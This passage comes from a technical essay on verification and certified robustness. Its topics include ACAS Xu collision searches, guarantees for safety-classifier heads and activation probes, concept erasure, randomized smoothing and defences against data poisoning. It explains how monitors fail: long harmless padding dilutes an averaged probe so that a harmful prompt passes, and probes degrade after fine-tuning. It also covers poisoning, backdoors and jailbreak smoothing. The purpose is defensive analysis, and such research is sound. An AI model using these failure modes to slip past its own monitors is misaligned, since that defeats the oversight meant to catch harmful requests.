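The guarantee depends on assumptions about the limits, but not about the backbone. *CAffNet* (2026) proves that its outputs satisfy any set of linear limits, even limits that change with the input, provided that at least one output satisfies them all. If one limit requires at least 5 units of power and another allows at most 4, no output satisfies both, so the layer has nothing to project onto. For curved limits, Goertzen and colleagues approach the permitted set in repeated small steps. Under certain regularity conditions, their method meets the limits to within any tolerance the engineer chooses, so an engineer who can't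 accept a small overshoot should set the limits slightly tighter than required. When the limits depend on the input, the input must also be correct. A layer that computes a patient's maximum dose from their weight will enforce the wrong maximum if a nurse types 700 kilograms instead of 70.

### The form of a text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities. *Grammar-constrained decoding* removes from that list every token that would make the text invalid. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), if L is the set of valid texts and x is the text so far, the program allows a token v only if xvy belongs to L for some continuation y. Companies use this method to make models produce output that other software can read.

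Suppose a hospital's grammar allows only a field named "dose_mg" containing a whole number from 0 to 50. The model can't answer 500 or write an apology instead of a number, but it can still answer 40 when the right dose is 4.

The method also ensures only that a valid ending exists, and the model may not reach it. In the tests in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025), the program stops after 256 tokens or 100 rejected proposals and then fills in a valid ending itself. The remaining syntax errors came from timeouts. The tests measured separately whether the text was valid and whether it did what was asked.

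Enforcing the form can even make the content worse. Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, explain that the program checks only whether each token is valid so far, which distorts the choice between complete answers. In a made-up example, the grammar allows only two answers, "Safe" and "Unsafe". Without the grammar, the model starts with "Safe" 60% of the time, but in 99% of those cases it adds "only under supervision". It answers "Unsafe" the other 40% of the time. The model therefore gives the valid answer "Safe" in 0.6% of all cases and "Unsafe" in 40%, a ratio of about 1 to 67. With the grammar on, the model still starts with "Safe" 60% of the time, but the program blocks the rest of the sentence, so the user reads only "Safe". Özgü and colleagues train a small correction to the token probabilities that removes much of this distortion with almost no loss of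 speed.

Some newer methods constrain more than form. *ChopChop* (2025) checks at each step whether the unfinished program can still be completed into one that meets a stated structural condition. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) constrains the plans of household robots in two stages. The first makes every plan a valid list of actions, such as walking to the computer and grabbing the mouse. A valid list may still have the robot grab the mouse before walking to the computer, so the second stage enforces the order of actions and their preconditions. *AGDecode* (2026) describes constraints on meaning as much slower and more complex to enforce than constraints on form. Enforcing a constraint on meaning also requires a program that can decide whether the condition holds. Programmers can write one that checks whether every variable has a type, but nobody has one that can decide whether a sentence is true.

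### Collisions under ideal conditions

ACAS Xu is meant to keep aircraft apart, but none of the ten rules covers whether it does. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed all 45 networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed the most favourable conditions they could: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft carrying the system (the *ownship*) that follows each advisory instantly and exactly. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

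They searched backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 cells according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude all along. For each cell, their program computes exactly which states lead into it one second later, which is possible because the equations of motion are linear at a fixed rate of turn and can be run in reverse. It rounds these earlier states to a grid, runs the networks on the rounded values and keeps the states where the network's advice is the turn that leads to the collision. Then it goes back another second. If it runs out of earlier states, the collision can't happen. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, it has found a complete route from a normal start to a collision.

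The rounding slightly changes the system being searched, so Bak and Tran replayed the routes with the original networks and made the grid finer whenever no collision occurred. Even with the coarsest grid, they usually needed less than a minute to find a collision that the original networks also produced.

In one of these, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and keeps the ownship turning, but the two still come within 309 feet of each other.

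A second case is worse, because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. Based on their starting positions and headings, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. When the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system directs the ownship to turn right. The ownship is still turning right 54 seconds later, when the intruder is 254 feet away.

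In a third case, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The advice switches from weak left to strong right at that moment, and Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the collision.

Random testing would have missed many such cases. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions in each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude. Over 150 million encounters, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

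They did prove that no route leads to a collision if the ownship always flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. That proof applies to the system with rounding, so it protects an aircraft only if engineers build the rounding into its flight software. The networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the collisions don't show that the later, standardized version is unsafe.

### Why the rules did not prevent them

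A rule about single outputs has the form "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network. To state that the aircraft never collide, we also need a function F that describes their motion. If s is the state at one second, F(s, f(s)) is the state at the next, and the claim is that no sequence of states produced this way contains a collision. The rule doesn't mention F, so it would still hold if an aircraft's rudder jammed.

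The ten rules also cover few situations. In the encounter where the system steers the ownship into the intruder's path, none of the conditions listed in *Reluplex* holds at any point. Rules 1 to 4 apply only if the ownship is flying at 980 feet per second or faster. Rules 5 and 9 apply only if the intruder is flying no faster than 400 and 150 feet per second, respectively. Rules 7, 8 and 10 apply only if the aircraft are at different altitudes, and rule 6 only if their headings are almost exactly opposite, whereas here they never differ by more than 72 degrees. A self-correcting layer would therefore have left every output, and the ownship's course, unchanged.

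Even where a rule applies, it may apply too late to prevent a collision. Rule 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead on a nearly opposite course, with the two aircraft flying at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in at most 0.93 seconds. An aircraft with speed v that turns at rate ω moves about vωt²/2 sideways in time t. The strongest turn is 3 degrees (0.052 radians) per second, which moves the aircraft 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² / 2, or about 22 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other even if the network obeys the rule. Rule 3 is still a reasonable check that the network has learned something sensible.

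As Ladner and colleagues report, the ACAS Xu test in the 2026 verification competition still consists of these ten rules.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, remove the error the networks introduce by approximating the table, for a simplified horizontal system in which both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored the table's advice for the 0.35% of points where a network got it wrong. In use, the system checks this store first and runs the network only if it finds nothing. It therefore agrees with the table at every grid point, and it rounds everything in between to the nearest one. This guarantee is far more complete than ten rules, but it still covers only single outputs. If the table steers two aircraft into each other, the corrected system will too.

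### Rules that are strong enough

Rules about single outputs can prevent collisions if engineers derive them from how the vehicle moves. The engineers need a set S of states that includes every starting state and excludes every collision state. Each state in S must have at least one permitted action, and every action permitted there must keep the vehicle in S. A system that always takes a permitted action then stays in S and never collides.

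A car approaching a parked lorry shows how this works. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If its controller decides once a second, the car covers another 20 metres before the next decision. The controller may therefore hold its speed only if the gap is at least 60 metres, and must otherwise brake. If a final layer enforces this rule, the brakes work as assumed, and the car starts with enough room to stop, it will never hit the lorry, whatever network is driving.

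*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives rules of this kind for straight-line highway driving from a machine-checked proof about the cars' motion. Engineers can use the rules to verify a network in advance or to filter its outputs, and the guarantee has no time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the same idea to networks that tell aircraft to climb or descend. The check proved some of these networks safe, but found that another could tell a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then advise an unsafe descent at that rate.

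All these results depend on the model of motion. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved simplified networks safe for aircraft that respond to advice within certain bounds, and found that looser bounds can lead to unsafe encounters. The analysis may also leave some cases unsettled. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) studied two aircraft at the same altitude, flying at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second. After 12 days of computing, they had proved ACAS Xu safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The rest may or may not be safe, and in most of the difficult ones, the intruder approaches diagonally from the front. Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could recognise the unproved states during flight and switch to a more robust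 controller.

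## Does a proof about a probe or classifier head hold for real inputs?

The head of a safety classifier, unlike a cap on doses, is useful only if the backbone sends it the right activations. For the simplest heads, the proof is easy enough to do without a verifier.

### The worst corner of a box

Most probes and many heads are linear. They multiply each coordinate of the activation by a fixed weight, then add the products and a constant b. The *sigmoid* function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this sum z into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

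The sigmoid always rises with z, so the lowest score in a box is at the point where z is lowest. Each coordinate contributes to z separately, so this point is the corner where every coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

Suppose the head takes two coordinates, with weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and the box runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. The score is lowest at the corner (1, 1), where z = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5, this proves that the head flags every point in the box. Now suppose the backbone maps a harmful text to (0.2, 1.4), which is outside the box. There z = 0.4 − 1.4 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the score is 0.38, so the head doesn't flag the text. The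 certificate is still true, because it covers only points in the box.

Anyone who knows the weights of a linear head already knows exactly which points it flags, in this case those where 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. The certificate adds only the box, which is a guess about where harmful texts land.

### Boxes around 10,000 toxic texts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied this method to three guards they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts from a public collection through each guard and recorded the activations just before the head. They rotated the axes to line up with the directions in which these points were most spread out, then drew a box around the points. The rotation makes the box fit tightly. They rotated the weights in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged, so the result is exact.

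Every box contained a counterexample, a point that the head would pass. Kezins and colleagues also clustered the points and drew a smaller box around each cluster, but every configuration still contained counterexamples. They tried two thresholds for each guard. One best balances missed toxic texts against false alarms, and the other is low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

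| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Low threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Toxic test texts flagged at the balanced threshold | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Modelled coverage at the balanced threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Modelled coverage at the low threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

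Each single box was certain to contain a counterexample before anyone computed its corners, because it encloses all 10,000 points and at least one of them had already scored below both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues report these low scores as confirmation that the counterexamples reflect real misses and not just empty corners of the box. That is right for the single boxes but less clear for the clusters, because the clustering method they used can leave outliers out of every cluster. The lowest-scoring texts may not be in any of the smaller boxes, and the counterexamples there may be points that no text maps to.

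The same reasoning limits what verification can add to testing when the head is linear. Suppose we replace the box with the convex hull of the 10,000 points, which is the smallest convex region containing them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the original points, so its z is the same weighted average of their z values and can't be lower than the lowest of them. Proving that the head flags the whole hull is therefore equivalent to running the 10,000 texts and checking that it flags each one. A box covers more than the hull, but the extra space is in the corners, where there were no examples.

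One low-scoring text is enough to make a box fail, so the result also depends on every label being right. One of the misses that Kezins and colleagues print is a list of sexist remarks followed by a model's bland reply about news articles. Whether that exchange is harmful depends on whether the guard is meant to judge the prompt or the reply. An engineer could obtain a certificate by leaving out such texts, but the certificate would then not cover the texts that the guard misses.

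Kezins and colleagues also computed a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They modelled the toxic activations as one or more Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped clouds). A linear head turns each cloud into a bell curve of z values, whose centre and width follow from the weights, so they could calculate exactly how much of it lies above the threshold. The table lists this as modelled coverage.

The calculation is exact, but the clouds only approximate where toxic texts land, and apparently do so poorly. Llama's guard caught all 100 toxic texts in the test set. If it really missed a fifth of toxic texts, the chance of that would be 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion. BERT's guard flagged 86 of the 100, far more than a coverage of 55% would suggest. At the low threshold, BERT's coverage is given as 100%, yet one of the 10,000 texts scores 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. Lowering the threshold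 that far also makes BERT's guard flag 59 of 100 harmless texts, up from 6.

Kezins and colleagues make no claims about the backbone, and they certify nothing for kinds of harm, such as advice on self-harm, that are missing from the 10,000 texts. They list both as limitations.

### Which texts are in the box?

Their study directly tests the backbone premise, the assumption that the backbone sends every relevant text into the certified region. Before the final verification, they built the boxes from 9,900 toxic texts and checked how many of 100 other toxic texts fell inside. GPT-2's single box caught 83% of them, and Llama's caught only 23%. Llama's guard was the most accurate of the three, but even if its box had passed verification, the certificate would not have covered 77 of the 100 new texts.

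Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads harmful texts over a wider region, but much of the difference may arise because its activations have more coordinates. If 9,900 texts and a new one come from the same source, the chance that the new one has the highest or lowest value on a given coordinate, and so falls outside the box, is 2 in 9,901. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so these chances can add up to as much as 83%. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, which gives at most about 16%. The observed shares outside the box were 77% for Llama and 17% for GPT-2. By the same calculation, guaranteeing a chance below 1% for Llama would take about 820,000 texts, and the bigger box would be even harder to certify.

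Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, examine the embedding gap in detail. Because sentences are separate points with nothing in between, usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to any sentence. The backbone may also put sentences with different meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting three numbers for a set of regions:

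- *Verifiability* is the percentage of the regions in which a verifier proves that the classifier always gives the same answer.
- *Generalisability* measures how well the verified regions capture new sentences with the intended meaning, which a program generates by altering known ones.
- *Embedding error* measures how often sentences with a different meaning land in the regions as well.

One example of an embedding error comes from a classifier that recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a robot. One user writes, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model asked to rephrase this produced a question about whether the reader enjoys conversation. If the embeddings of both messages fall in the same verified region, the classifier will provably misclassify the second as asking whether the user is talking to a robot.

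Enlarging a region usually improves generalisability but lowers verifiability. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes drawn around a sentence and its rewordings, as in safeNLP, were both more generalisable and more verifiable than fixed-shape regions around a single sentence. Better size and better shape each contributed to the gain. Training the classifier on points from these boxes made more of the boxes verifiable without lowering generalisability.

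In these terms, the single boxes of Kezins and colleagues had zero verifiability, and the 83% and 23% shares measure generalisability. GPT-2's box also contained many of the harmless test texts. If someone retrained the head until it passed on that box, the certificate would prove that the guard raises false alarms on those texts.

This makes a certificate easier to interpret, but generalisability and embedding error are estimates from samples. Generalisability also depends on the program that writes the new sentences. If the program only swaps letters and rephrases, the measure is weak evidence about requests in another language.

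### From activations back to the input

One way to avoid describing harmful texts is to start from a single text and work out how far the input can change before the decision changes. In the worked example, z is at least 1.5 everywhere in the box. Moving an activation changes z by at most √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 per unit of distance, so every activation in the box has to move at least r = 1.5/2.24 = 0.67 before z reaches zero. This distance r is the margin.

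Now suppose that the backbone f never magnifies a distance by more than a factor L, its *Lipschitz constant*:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

If a text x has an activation in the box and another input x′ is less than r/L away from x, their activations are less than L · (r/L) = r apart, so the head flags x′ too. A margin of r in activation space therefore gives a radius of r/L at the input, and this proof covers the whole classifier. The radius is 0.067 when L = 10, but only 0.00000067 when L = 1,000,000.

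The simplest way to bound L for a network is to multiply the bounds for its layers, so twenty layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 2^20, or about a million. The true value may be far smaller, because each layer may stretch different directions from the one before, but someone has to prove that. Attention layers are harder to bound because they multiply quantities that depend on the input. A product changes faster when its factors are larger, so it has no finite L unless the inputs stay within known limits. Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input, gives a radius without any bound on L.

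For text, even a small L may not help. A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, and x is the sequence of these lists. Changing one token replaces its list with another that is a fixed distance away. If the two closest lists are 1 unit apart, a radius of 0.067 contains no text except the original, and L would have to be below 0.67 for the guarantee to cover a change of even one token. The same radius around a photograph contains many slightly altered photographs, so the method is more useful for images. A company that wants to catch every request for poison needs to cover rewordings that may not share any words with the original request and are far from it.

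### Proving that a concept is gone

Some engineers want to prove that a head can't read certain information from the activations. For example, a company may want to stop a model that screens job applicants from using their gender. *LEACE* (2023) gives a method for editing the activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept, and proves that the edit is the smallest that achieves this, measured by average squared distance.

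The proof uses the fact that a linear reader's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activation, so two groups with the same average activation get the same average output. *LEACE* shows that in this case no linear reader can do better than one that always gives the same answer. If the averages differ, some linear reader can do better.

Erasing a concept from linear readers therefore means making the groups' average activations equal. The method subtracts the overall average and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. It then deletes the directions that correlate with the concept and undoes the rescaling. With two groups, it needs to delete only one direction.

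A nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept. Suppose that after the edit, one coordinate has the values −1, −1 and 2 for three texts with the concept and 0, 0 and 0 for three texts without it. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies. But the squares are 1, 1 and 4 for the texts with the concept and 0 for the others, so a classifier that squares the coordinate can separate the groups perfectly.

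Even a linear score with a cutoff is of some use here, since the rule "below −0.5" flags two of the three texts with the concept and none without it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a reader's average loss under a *convex* loss function, the kind that engineers normally use for training. A count of right and wrong answers is not convex. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about rankings, noting that a linear score can still indicate which of two texts has the concept when the averages are equal. It therefore also tests erasure against nonlinear readers.

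A proof about linear classifiers does not establish that a language model has stopped using gender, because the layers after the edited activations are nonlinear. *LEACE* applies the edit at every layer to make it less likely that the model still uses gender. The reason to expect this to work is that networks seem to store many features linearly, which is an empirical observation and not part of the proof.

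The edit also guarantees equal averages only for the population of texts from which the engineers computed it. If next year's applicants write differently, the averages for men and women may differ despite the edit, and a linear reader could then detect gender.

### How probes cope with changed inputs

Most probes in use have no certificate, but tests of them show how far activations move when conditions change. A probe's weights are fixed after training, so if its accuracy drops on new texts, the backbone must be mapping those texts to activations that the weights no longer separate into the two groups. A certificate for the probe would still be true despite the drop in accuracy.

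Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe such a drop at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. The simplest kind of probe averages the scores it gives to each token, so a long harmless text can dilute the scores from a short harmful passage.

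Suppose the head from the worked example scores the average activation of a prompt's tokens. The tokens of a harmful passage have activations around (1.5, 0.5), inside the box, where z = 3. The harmless text around it has activations near (−1, 1), where z = −2.5. If the passage makes up a tenth of the prompt's tokens, the average z is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−2.5) = −1.95, and the score is 0.12. The average activation is outside the box, and the prompt passes.

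Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text instead of averaging over everything, which made them more accurate on long prompts. The probes also needed varied training data, and the methods did little against attackers who adapt to the probe. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tested having a language model take over whenever the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low. This combination made fewer errors than either alone and called the language model for less than 10% of prompts. But the language model never checks a prompt that the probe has scored confidently and wrongly.

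Changes other than length also matter. Researchers usually measure a probe by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an ordinary probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUC of only 63.0% on another set, with the same language model. A probe that uses reference examples as anchors scored 75.3%, so the activations still held information that the ordinary probe did not use.

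The training data may be part of the problem. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that engineers almost always train such probes on synthetic texts, which may not cover what users will write. A high AUC on similar synthetic texts is weak evidence that a probe detects the intended concept. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a probe with an AUC of 99.8% may not be identifying malicious content. For instance, if all the malicious examples were written in the same style, the probe could have learned to detect that style.

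The model may also change while the texts stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models, applied common updates to the models, and retested the probes without retraining them. When the update stored the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, the probes' AUC fell by five percentage points or more in only about 1% to 3% of cases. After fine-tuning (further training on new examples), it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Performance fell most for probes for personal information and least for probes related to refusals.

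A small fall in AUC can come with a larger fall in the share of harmful requests a probe catches. For probes that detect such requests, the median fall in AUC over all updates was 2.4 percentage points. But when Duan set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts caused false alarms, the median share of harmful requests caught fell by 10 points.

These losses were mostly reversible. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of their accuracy, so fine-tuning had moved the information rather than destroyed it. Duan could also realign the new activations with the old ones without labelled examples, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it in a targeted test. Engineers who use a certified probe therefore have to recheck where texts land in activation space after every fine-tuning run, even if they haven't changed the probe or its proof.

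Other probes have generalized better to new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests probes that detect when a language model has mixed up which obligation in a text belongs to whom. In all six models tested, the probes still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, without retraining, when the test used new names and obligations, new filler text or a different amount of interfering material. The average advantage was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136).

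Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies how models represent *reward hacking*, which means finding a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, such as copying a remembered solution. The researchers took simple synthetic code examples and computed the difference between the average activations with and without cheating, which is the kind of difference that LEACE removes. This direction also responded to ordinary web texts about gaming a metric, such as one about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. Goodfire says that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the web texts are good evidence that the direction reflects a general concept and not a quirk of the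 code examples.

The test results differ because the tests changed different things. Averaging made probes vulnerable to long prompts, while new names and filler text did little harm to the probes in *Legible Failures*. Nobody has a theory that predicts from a probe's weights which changes it will still work under, so engineers have to test each change.

Demand for such monitors is growing nonetheless. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors that read activations in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be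 a primary defence.

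## Which machine-learning certificates hold whatever the rest of the model does?

A certificate for a probe does not cover a text that the backbone maps to an unexpected representation. Some certificates avoid this problem because they cover, rather than part of the network, a procedure that runs whole models many times, on altered inputs or with altered training data, and combines the answers. These certificates hold whatever the models compute, because the proof only bounds how many answers an attacker could have changed.

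### Voting over noisy pictures

Randomized smoothing came up earlier as a way to get a safe radius around an input without bounding how much the backbone magnifies distances. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify a picture x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f gives most often over all such noisy copies:

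g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same class for every picture less than R away from x, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "swan" and the other 10% "goose", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 corresponds to changing one pixel by 163 of its 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 5 levels each.

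The proof works because moving a picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. The worst possible f gives all its "swan" answers on the side facing away from the shift. For that f, the probability of "swan" falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where "goose" can be equally likely. Since this is the worst case, the proof only requires knowing how often f gives each answer. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

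The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the system and chooses any change smaller than R. It requires extra computing time and reduces accuracy. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. Classifying a picture without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote towards a tie, so that the system often abstains.

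*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% error rate is too high where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering it takes far more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated, because if all 100,000 copies get the same label, cutting the failure chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only reduces the largest radius one can claim from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. *LipNeXt* offers certificates without sampling for networks of up to billions of parameters, but they rely on a bound on how much the network magnifies distances, so they depend on the network's design.

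Accuracy suffers because f has to recognise pictures through heavy noise, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a specially trained noise remover in front of an existing classifier, which works even for commercial vision services that customers can only query. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided any new training by connecting a published diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise, to a published classifier. The proof needs no changes because the two models together serve as f.

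The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that each system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The numbers in brackets are accuracy without any attack.

| Size of change | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

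The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is right on 88.6% of pictures by itself, so smoothing lowers accuracy by about six points at the lowest noise level. For changes of size 3.0, their system was 7 points behind the best specially trained ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) has since made certification nearly ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy. It does this by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the model, which requires access to the model's internals and not just its answers.

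### Voting over slices of the training data

An attacker may also tamper with the training data, for example by posting mislabelled pictures where a company is likely to collect them. To defend against this, Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) splits the training set into slices, trains one classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. A *hash function*, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, decides which slice the example goes into. The number depends only on that example, so adding or deleting one example changes one slice and at most one vote.

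A changed vote can narrow the gap by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. Suppose 51 classifiers vote 36 to 15 that a picture shows a stop sign. Adding or deleting ten training examples can change at most ten votes, so "stop sign" still wins by at least 26 to 25. Eleven could make it 25 to 26. In general, the result withstands (n₁ − n₂)/2 added or deleted examples, rounded down, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. If the gap is even, the tie-breaking rule may lower this by one. An altered example counts as two, because altering it amounts to deleting one example and adding another, possibly in a different slice, so the 36-to-15 vote withstands only five altered examples.

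The certificate holds whatever the attacker writes into the poisoned examples, and the classifiers can be any kind of network. But the classifiers' training must be exactly repeatable, so engineers have to fix the order of the examples and the random numbers used.

The main drawback is that each classifier learns from very little data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added or deleted training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, they could guarantee at least half against only nine, out of 50,000 training images. If the attacker can change only labels, the guarantee covers more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. In that version, every classifier also learns from all the images without their labels, so the guarantee requires that nobody has tampered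 with the images.

Similarly, if engineers start all 51 classifiers from the same pretrained backbone, someone who poisoned the backbone's training data could change every vote at once. A certificate that counts only the examples used in later training would not cover this. Voting also doesn't protect against tricks that work on cleanly trained models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method covers *backdoors* (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training) only if the trigger would fail without poisoned data.

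Voting over slices may leave little room for a fundamentally better method. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible, such voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat stronger guarantees by using each example in several classifiers in a fixed pattern. The plain count is also pessimistic, because it treats every poisoned slice as a lost vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) is the first work to analyse the networks' internals to determine how much damage false labels can do to such a vote.

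The shortage of data per slice remains a problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies classifiers for linked items, such as papers that cite one another. If engineers simply divide the links among more than about 30 slices, the vote becomes less accurate than a model that ignores links. An improved method restores accuracy to 70–80%. But when an attacker can tamper with both labels and links, there is too little data for more than about ten slices, and there is almost no usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

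*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to language models by having them vote on each token. One test used an attack that poisons a tenth of the examples from which a model learns people's preferences, to make the model bring up a chosen subject. With Starbucks as the subject, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.56% of the time against a vote of 20. This improvement is not certified, because a vote of 20 can guarantee a result against at most ten poisoned examples, far fewer than a tenth of such a dataset.

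### Erasing words from a prompt

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, so defences for language models change characters or words instead. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. It needs only the model's answers, but its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. For two kinds of attack, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper derives a probabilistic certificate from a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes.

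This weaker premise is still about how the model reacts to damaged prompts, which engineers have to estimate from known attacks. A wrapper can therefore run without access to the model's internals, but its guarantee still depends on how the model behaves. Newer methods raise the same question of whether the guarantee depends on the model's behaviour. One example is *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which analyses the whole family of smoothing defences and whose method works on closed models.

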